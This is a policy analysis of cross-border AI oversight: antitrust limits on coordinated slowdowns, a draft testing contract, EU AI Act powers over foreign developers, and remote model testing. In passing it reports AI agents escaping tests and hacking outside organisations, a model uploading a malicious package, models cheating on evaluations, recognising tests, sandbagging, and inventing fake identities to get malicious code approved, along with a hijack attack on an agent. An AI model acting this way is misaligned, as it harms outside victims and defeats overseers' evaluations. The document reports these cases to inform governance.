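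Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that the reports and audits would have much force. He thinks a company determined to game its risk report could do so, and outsiders could at most notice. He also quotes Amodei's position that obeying the new law should not protect a developer from being sued for careless harm. This liability may matter more to B than the five requirements. Only American authorities could enforce the requirements, but a hospital in B harmed by a badly guarded model could, at least in principle, sue the developer without any agreement in place.

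### When competitors promise each other to slow down

A developer that holds back a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it would like its rivals to promise to hold back too. In the United States, such an agreement can be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including those that competitors make only to limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that the court's choice between these two approaches will decide the case, and that a safety motive probably won't save an agreement from outright condemnation if the court takes the first.

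An agreement between companies to slow down together looks like a limit on output. They have a much better chance under the rule of reason if they fund safety research jointly and each decides its own timetable. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an uncomfortably close precedent, an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

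Four chatbot subscribers made a similar argument on September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

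The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Welcoming an essay doesn't amount to agreeing on a date or a limit, and Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain safety conversations, which suggests that at least some of those conversations had not happened. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin safety work, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). Still, the suit shows how quickly even public statements can lead to a claim.

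By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An analysis on Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. His predecessor Lina Khan also saw no need for special treatment. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits genuine work on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any company with a concrete concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

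Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If that is right, the rule of reason allows less than Kanter's remarks imply, and companies that want to agree on pace would need Congress to act.

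Companies have little guidance on which collaborations the Justice Department and the FTC would challenge. Under guidelines from 2000, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration whose members held no more than 20% of the market, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had issued no replacement by July, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. A 20% limit would hardly have helped the leading developers anyway, since together they hold far more of the market.

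Developers have two partial assurances that sharing safety information won't break antitrust law. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. By analogy, developers can probably warn each other about a way to bypass their safeguards, but should not discuss release dates. They can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, although a court may find it persuasive.

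The promise to B largely avoids this problem, because a testing institute doesn't compete with the developer. B could lose that advantage by acting as a go-between. If it told three developers that each one's promise would take effect only when the other two had signed, a plaintiff could call the result a slowdown agreement among competitors. B should negotiate with each developer separately, keep each one's launch plans from the others, and avoid making any developer's promise depend on a rival's. It should also set the threshold itself because, as *The "Safety" Cartel* points out, a company that helps choose a safety threshold gains some influence over when its competitors can release their models.

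### A clause for A and B

The following clause puts the promise into a contract. The figures are starting points for negotiation, and lawyers in each country would need to adapt the wording.

> 1. Duty. The Developer will not release a model until the Institute has run the Capability Test on it. If the model solves more than 20 of the 100 tasks, the Developer will not release it until its safeguards have passed the Safeguard Test. "Release" means giving access to anyone except the Developer's staff and the testers. The schedule sets the number of attempts, the tools, the text limit and the pass mark.
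> 2. Notice. The Developer will tell the Institute about each planned release at least 30 days ahead and provide the access the tests require. If the Institute has not reported its results within 21 days of receiving access, the Developer may release the model.
> 3. Cure. A party that believes the other is in breach will give it written notice, with reasons. The other party has 10 days to fix the breach. If the Developer has released a model without a required test or pass, it will suspend access within 24 hours of the notice.
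> 4. Remedy. If the breach continues, the Institute may announce it publicly, ask the arbitrators to order the model's withdrawal, and claim a fixed sum for each day of breach from a deposit held by an independent bank.
> 5. Forum. Arbitrators sitting in country C will decide disputes under C's law, and may make urgent orders within five days. An expert whom both parties accept may inspect the tasks and records at the Institute, and will tell the arbitrators only whether the Institute ran and graded the test correctly. The Institute will not claim state immunity.
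> 6. Host government. If A's government forbids something this clause requires, the Developer will apply for permission and, unless the order forbids it, tell the Institute within 24 hours. The order excuses the Developer only from what it forbids. While the order prevents testing, the Developer will not release the model in B. After 60 days, the Institute may accept tests by a body in A or end the agreement.

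The 21-day limit protects the developer from an institute that is slow or delays a launch on purpose. The expert protects the developer from bad grading without showing it the questions. If the developer plans to publish the weights, suspending access can't remedy a breach, so B should insist on longer notice and a larger deposit.

The paragraph on the host government is a compromise. B would prefer that an order from A freeze the release everywhere, but few developers would sign a contract with B that let an order from A stop their sales worldwide. Limiting the freeze to B keeps an untested model out of B's hospitals and gives the developer a commercial reason to press A for permission. It does not protect B from an attacker who uses the model elsewhere.

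An order that the developer is forbidden to mention is harder to deal with. The contract could require the developer to confirm every week that no order prevents it from meeting its obligations, so that a missed confirmation would alert the institute. A's government might treat the silence as a disclosure, so the developer should take legal advice before agreeing to this term.

No arbitrator can overrule A's government, and A's courts may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with A's public policy. Only A can reduce that risk. It could promise B, in a treaty or even a non-binding letter, to exempt named testers from any future access order, or to give the institute a few days' warning to finish a test under way.

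## How can a regulator hold a developer in another country to its duties?

A regulator in B can impose duties on a foreign developer without the signed contract that B's institute needs, because a developer that wants to sell its model in B has to accept B's terms of sale, wherever it keeps the weights. The European Union has taken this approach furthest. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) in its 27 countries. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

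If B is an EU member, its institute can't use these powers itself, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The institute can offer the Commission evidence and expertise, but the Commission decides what to do with them.

### An address inside the EU

A regulator that wants to question a company in another country needs a contact it can write to, and EU law often requires the company to appoint one. Friedl (2025), in an article for the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists EU laws with this requirement on personal data, online platforms and medical devices.

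Article 54 of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, extends the device to AI models. A developer established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market. The developer does this by a written mandate, which must empower the representative to:

- check that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation and met its other duties;
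- keep a copy of that documentation at the authorities' disposal for ten years after the model goes on the market;
- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, all the information needed to show compliance;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model, including when it is part of another product;
- receive the authorities' letters, alongside the developer or in its place.

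The documentation covers the model's design and size, how the developer trained it, and on what kinds of data. For the most capable models, it also covers test methods and results. It does not include the weights, so the developer can keep them in country A while somebody in the EU holds the documentation and has a legal duty to answer questions.

If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The developer then needs a new representative, and candidates will probably ask why the last one left.

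Developers of open-source models don't need a representative if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights and information about its design and use are public. The exception does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations falls into this category. A Chinese company that publishes a small model under these conditions needs no representative for it, but probably needs one for its largest model.

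### What the Commission can demand

According to the European Commission, the AI Office's first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues". If these are not sufficient, the Office may use formal powers, of which there are four main ones.

| Power | What the Commission can require | When |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Documents and answers | On request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code | The documents were not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
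| Measures (Article 93) | Steps to comply or to reduce a risk, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | Where necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a risk needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a developer can be fined as much for refusing access to its model or supplying misleading documents as for breaching a safety duty. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, including the leading developers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

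The European Commission's text of *Article 92* is brief about what access means. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which fills in the details, is much more demanding. The Commission may ask for access to the weights, to the computers that host the model, and to everything the developer's own employees can reach. It can also set a minimum speed for the connection. Access to weights need not mean a copy in Brussels, since each decision specifies the technical means, and the Commission could choose to examine them on the developer's machines. (The EU's code of practice for developers is vaguer about access for outside evaluators. As Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out, it asks for "appropriate" access without explaining what that is.)

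The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's queries. B's institute would want the same protection for its 100 tasks, but the regulation makes secret logging more costly and no easier to detect.

The promise about the 100 tasks could become enforceable in the EU. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, a developer in talks with the AI Office can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding by decision. The developer in A could offer its promise to B this way, at least for releases in the EU. If the developer broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen the case. The Commission would be a much stronger enforcer than B's institute, but B could not make it act.

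In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, as well as initial evidence of a breach. A developer might well challenge such an order in court, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim orders and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in a law's details, not create new powers.

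### Protecting what the Commission collects

Developers have reason to worry about a regulator with this much access. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, a journalist asked how the Commission would keep the model out of the wrong hands. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission's spokesperson promised precautions but gave no specifics.

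Under the July regulation, the Commission must assess an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and can dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities and their experts to keep trade secrets and source code confidential.

The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. If B's institute has signed a testing contract with the developer, the Commission may hesitate to appoint the institute's testers as independent experts, even though they know the model best.

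B's test tasks are also at some risk of disclosure. A developer facing a fine has a right to see the evidence. It receives redacted copies of every document that the Commission's preliminary findings mention, and a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can read the file without redactions. If the findings rely on B's tasks, the developer's outside experts might read them. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the defence. Before lending its tasks, B's institute should ask whether the Commission intends to use them as evidence, and if so, lend a set that it can stop using afterwards.

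### When the machines and staff are abroad

The evaluation power depends on the developer's cooperation. Articles 92 and 93 do not entitle EU officials to enter a building in California. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added inspections for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Officials may question staff, copy records and seal rooms, but they may enter only premises "located in the Union". OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, but their main research teams are elsewhere, and their weights probably are too.

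Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people and that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations. If a company refuses to make an engineer in San Francisco available, the Commission can't compel the engineer to attend and can only penalize the company financially.

Fines are similarly limited because American courts have traditionally declined to collect penalties for foreign governments. The Commission would have to rely on money and property that the developer has in Europe. Fines therefore put strong pressure on a company with millions of European subscribers, but little on one that gives its model away from a server in Asia and earns nothing in the EU.

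A's government can also forbid what the Commission demands. If A issued an order like the American one of June 2026, and the Commission asked for access to the same model, the developer would have to disobey one of them. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation makes an exception for this, although the Commission must consider proportionality when it sets a fine.

Before August, the Commission could not compel developers to cooperate. By May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without obtaining access, although the UK's AISI had already tested the model. In June Anthropic agreed to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to its programme for selected partners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). By September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU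 cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents this as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. That overstates the evidence, since Anthropic made its first offer two months before the Commission's powers took effect. The prospect of compulsion may have helped, but nobody has shown that it did.

### The inquiry into the escaped agents

The Commission's first prominent case concerns AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) that broke out of test environments in 2026, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. In September, Anthropic added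 that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, and that one of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that in October the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. On November 6 it asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that it asked because the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

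On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Two days later, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had so far used only the mildest of its formal powers, the request for information.

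The companies may have a good defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) and Punto Informatico both reported that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the escapes. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during the test itself, but that they take effect once a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

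The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) noted that nobody is sure how it applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. The exception seems a poor fit, because the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and no one at either company intended to attack a stranger's servers. The Commission has a better case if the escaped model was already on sale in the EU, because the developer then had a continuing duty to assess and reduce that model's risks. For an unreleased model, the Commission's case depends on the official's broad reading, which no court has tested.

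Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, after the first incidents. The companies could therefore argue that a fine for those incidents would be retroactive. That argument would be weaker if the Commission's case concerned late or incomplete answers to its autumn questions.

Even if the Commission wins, its strongest remedy is to take a model off the European market. That doesn't suit this kind of harm, because these agents did their damage during tests, before or apart from any sale. B's institute could close the same gap in its own promise by adding a separate duty to report any test in which a model reaches outside systems, with a deadline short enough that B learns of the test before the press reports it.

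The case could also become a diplomatic dispute. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. Civil society groups, meanwhile, have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Do American state laws reach foreign developers?

A US regulator dealing with a developer in the EU or China would have to rely mainly on state law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds four duties common to the laws of California, New York and Illinois and to the EU's code of practice. Developers must adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' dangerous abilities, and reduce the risks they find. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws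 take effect in January 2027.

The laws differ more in how a regulator would learn of a problem. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's deadlines depend on severity. Illinois requires independent audits. Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory outside evaluation but removed it from the final texts. In the EU, the code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, requires outside testing. Virkkunen called such testing an obligation under the AI Act, but CSIS notes that the Act's text doesn't require it.

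As written, the state laws can cover foreign developers. California's law covers any developer, foreign or domestic, that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, applied to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A Chinese company that sells access to a large enough model in New York could therefore have duties there.

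In practice, California's law is harder to apply to foreign developers than the EU's. Its computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a foreign developer that trains its models with less computing power may fall outside the law, however capable the models are. The state would also have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over the company and then collect the penalty, and collection is difficult if the company has no office or income in the United States. The federal government may not help, since President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

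These laws are still of some use to B when the developer is American, because B can read the published safety frameworks and compare them with what the developer has told it. But the incident reports go to American authorities, so B would need their cooperation to see the details.

### Can a representative do more than repeat the developer?

An obvious weakness of the EU's system is that the representative may know only what the developer has told it. Article 54 requires the representative to verify that the developer has met its duties, and requires the developer to make this possible. But it gives the representative no explicit right to run the model, question engineers or read logs. The representative also has a financial reason not to investigate thoroughly, because it would lose a client if it found a breach and resigned. If OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, its representative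 could hardly have warned the AI Office.

The representative's file can still be useful when the Commission has other information to compare it with. Two channels can provide such information without going through the representative. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure reporting tool that the AI Office runs for people who work with developers. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they think its developer has broken the rules.

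Suppose the file in the EU records that a model solved 18 of 100 cyber tasks before launch, and an engineer reports that other internal runs reached 35. The Commission can ask the representative for the file and the developer for the missing runs. If their answers don't explain the difference, the Commission has grounds to demand access to the model and run its own tests. The developer can't replace the old figure unnoticed, because the representative has held a copy since launch. The Commission can also punish a misleading answer, even if the model turns out to be safe.

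A country outside the EU that is writing its own law could make the representative more useful without moving any weights. It could require the developer to give the representative a fingerprint of each released version, send it incident reports when senior managers get them, and name an engineer who must answer its questions. It could also make the developer pay the representative's fee several years in advance, so that the representative would lose less money by resigning. A country with a large market could probably insist on all four. A developer might choose not to sell in a small market under those terms, so a small country would do better to copy the EU's rules closely enough that the same representative and file satisfy both.

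## How do overseas institutes test a model they do not hold?

Whether B relies on a contract or on a regulator's powers, someone has to run the 100 cyber tasks while the model stays on the developer's servers in A. Testing institutes do this remotely by sending prompts over a network and getting answers back. AISI had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. Its access has since depended on the goodwill of a few companies and, as became clear in September 2026, of the White House.

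### One test from start to finish

B's institute and the developer first agree on the subject of the test, the number of tasks, the tools the model may use, the cap on text and the number of days. The developer learns that its model will be given 100 cyber tasks but doesn't see any of them. It then opens accounts for testers whose names it has checked. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically, since anyone who steals the password to a forgotten account could use it.

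The institute also has to record which version of the model it is testing. It may get an early snapshot, as AISI did with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a good deal during a four-week test, so the institute may test a version that the public never uses. The institute can limit this problem by rerunning some of its tasks on the final version, and all of them if the scores have changed.

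For the capability test, the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse requests, and turns off the filters that screen prompts and answers. For the safeguard test, it supplies the version trained to refuse and turns the filters back on. If the tester can turn each filter on and off separately, it can tell which layer of protection stopped an attack.

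AISI tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and that the models' cyber safeguards were off. The models started on one computer without login details and had to obtain an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the company's research network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

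Under a text cap of 50 million tokens, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have ended too early to succeed.

In a test that uses a simulated network, the network normally runs on the institute's machines and only the model runs on the developer's. The model has to read the task and the result of every command it tries, so all of that text passes through the developer's servers. From full logs, the developer could reconstruct much of the network, but not the parts the model never reached or the grading rule. Both sides can read the model's answers as soon as it produces them. A promise not to keep logs helps only if the institute trusts the developer.

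Only the institute grades the answers, and it has to read the transcripts as well as count successes. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the solution in the test software, its score is weak evidence of whether it could attack a real company.

B then shows the developer a draft with the scores and a description of the methods, but not the tasks. The developer can correct factual errors and ask B to leave out secrets, but B should make the final decision on the score. In return, B can ask the developer to confirm that the findings do not contradict its own internal results. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI confirmed this when METR, an American evaluation group, tested one of its models. Such a statement reveals almost nothing, but a developer that had privately seen its model solve 35 tasks would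 have to lie in writing to make it.

The public usually sees the least of this testing. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, AISI had tested 22 models but published only two detailed evaluations. The Zero Energy report is more open and describes the test's limits at length. For example, the network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A developer that saw only the score could not have found that mistake, which is a good reason for the contract between A and B to let an independent expert inspect the test.

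Institutes often have little time to do all this. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week allows about four runs of the length GPT-6 Astra needed if the institute does them one after another, and more if the developer lets it run many at once. The draft clause for A and B gives the institute 21 calendar days, or about 15 business days. To match the code, B would have to ask for 28 calendar days, which just fits within the 30 days' notice.

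### How much can a remote tester conclude?

Remote access can mean anything from a chat window to a detailed view of the model's inner workings. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that developers and testers could describe the access they were agreeing to. They match the levels to the standards in the EU's code, with AL1 as the minimum.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it can conclude | What it exposes |
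|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Answers and written reasoning, from versions with and without safeguards; basic facts about training and protections | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses | Ways round the safeguards, and enough answers to imitate some behaviour |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also the probabilities of possible next words, the filters' responses, and the ability to train the model further | A more precise score, and a better idea of the most the model can do | Parts of the model's design; training data and methods that could help people misuse it |
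| AL3 ("white-box") | Also the model's internal calculations, direct access to the filters, details of the training data and full internal test reports | The most accurate assessment, including hidden behaviour and deliberate underperformance | Enough to help someone reconstruct parts of the model or copy the developer's methods |

Even AL3 does not require the developer to send anyone the weights. The developer can let testers examine the model's internal calculations through an interface or on its own premises.

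The higher levels help B most when the score is low. If the model solves 60 of the 100 tasks, AL1 was enough to show that it can do them. If it solves 12, a better prompt might have raised the score to 25. At AL2, B could briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks and test it again. If the copy still solves about 12, B has much more reason to believe the score.

A sensible agreement might give B AL1 access to every model and AL2 access to any model that scores between 10 and 20. That rule would miss a model that deliberately scored very low, so B should also be able to demand AL2 access to a few models of its choice. More information can't always replace deeper access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who can only send prompts may still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, even if they know the whole training set.

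Testing by prompt alone is also becoming less reliable. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that around 40 specialists who met in May 2026 worried that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. They thought testers might need access to the model's raw reasoning and internal states.

In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knew this much about its testers could easily guess that it was being tested.

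Developers have already granted parts of AL2. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguard filters, along with details of how the filters worked and where they were known to fail. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a closed model. The table's claims for AL3 therefore rest mainly on research with open models.

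### What the developer risks

A folder of a model's answers does not contain its weights, and nobody can use the folder to run the model or alter it. But a rival can use it to train an imitation, the process known as distillation. The rival collects many prompts $x$ and the original model's answers $y$, then adjusts its own model $q$ to make those answers more likely, by minimising the average of

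$$-\log q(y \mid x).$$

The rival's model ends up with different weights but gives similar answers to similar prompts. If the developer also discloses the probabilities of the words the model did not output, the rival learns more from each prompt and needs fewer of them. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have distilled its models through automated queries. OpenAI was alleging misuse of its ordinary interface, not a break-in.

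B's institute has no reason to build a rival model, but its test transcripts would interest someone who wants to build one. They show a model working with its safeguards off, which ordinary customers never see. Each successful GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy involved tens of millions of tokens, though many were probably text the model read or reread. B should guard the transcripts about as carefully as its test questions.

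Hurel and colleagues set out the developer's risks in a matrix of access types and possible harms. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps significantly, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. A dash means that they gave no rating. These are some of the ratings:

| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Getting round safeguards | Accidental leak | Access that outlasts the test |
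|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | Medium | High | – |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | High |

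The ratings are expert judgements based on three workshops, consultations and published research, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project and would have to grant this kind of access, although the study argues against blanket restrictions. The study covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, so B's institute can use it only by analogy.

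The matrix suggests that both sides should be careful about further training, which belongs to AL2. Hurel and colleagues class it as a power to change the model's internals, the riskiest type of access in their study, but Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Both views are reasonable, because the risk depends on how the developer provides the training. If B trains a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, B can't tamper with the model that customers use. The copy might still be dangerous while it exists, so both sides should agree on who can use it and when the developer will delete it.

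Some of the study's recommended protections would cause problems for B. The study recommends that the developer review patterns in the tester's queries, but this could reveal the tasks. The developer could instead monitor only the number of queries and the volume of text, which should be enough to detect an attempt at large-scale copying. The study also recommends that contracts require evaluators to destroy data. B would need its transcripts if a dispute went to arbitration, so the contract should let it keep an encrypted copy until the deadline for bringing a claim.

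Keeping the weights in A doesn't contain the model's actions, either. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents under test had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей* reports that the institute ran a fictional cyber scenario 122 times and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human to approve it.

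AISI found no actual damage. Its normal procedures allowed the agents onto the internet, so they had not escaped. In October AISI described the security changes it had made since and said that work remained. B can learn from this by keeping its cyber tasks off the open internet and by settling in the contract who must warn the victims and who pays if a model under test attacks somebody.

### How AISI works with developers and other institutes

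AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and some go beyond testing finished models. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous abilities and safeguards in May 2026. In July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

AISI announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, saying the office would help it hire more people, collaborate closely with its American counterpart and engage with the wider research community. An office there makes it easier to meet engineers and solve problems during a test, but it does not give the institute the weights or exempt it from export law. The June 2026 order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so British testers in San Francisco had no more right to use Fable than their colleagues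 in London.

Developers cooperate partly because they get expert help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections blocked them, and a shorter test might have ended there. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

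AISI and its American counterpart have also tested models together. Under an April 2024 agreement, they planned to run joint tests and to share research, staff and access to models. They tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Each institute ran its own tests on each model, and they published the findings together, in November 2024 for Claude and December for o1.

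Raconteur reports that Claude far outperformed the other models in biological research, but that the testers found several ways round its safeguards. Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails* reports that, with specialist software, Claude could match and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Publicly known tricks defeated the safeguards in most cases. The o1 results were harder to interpret. The model did worse than an older OpenAI model at general reasoning and coding, and had unusual problems with reliability and tool use. Faults like these can make an unreleased model look less able than the version customers will get, so B should retest after the developer has fixed them.

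In July 2025 the international network of institutes ran a joint exercise on AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK leading the work on cybersecurity. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods, so institutes without access to unreleased models could take part. In July 2026 the UK and US bodies worked together again to assess the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

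### The interruption in autumn 2026

In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AISI was among only a handful of organisations that had received both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in July, a parliamentary committee warned that recent American restrictions showed that even allies could cut the UK off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

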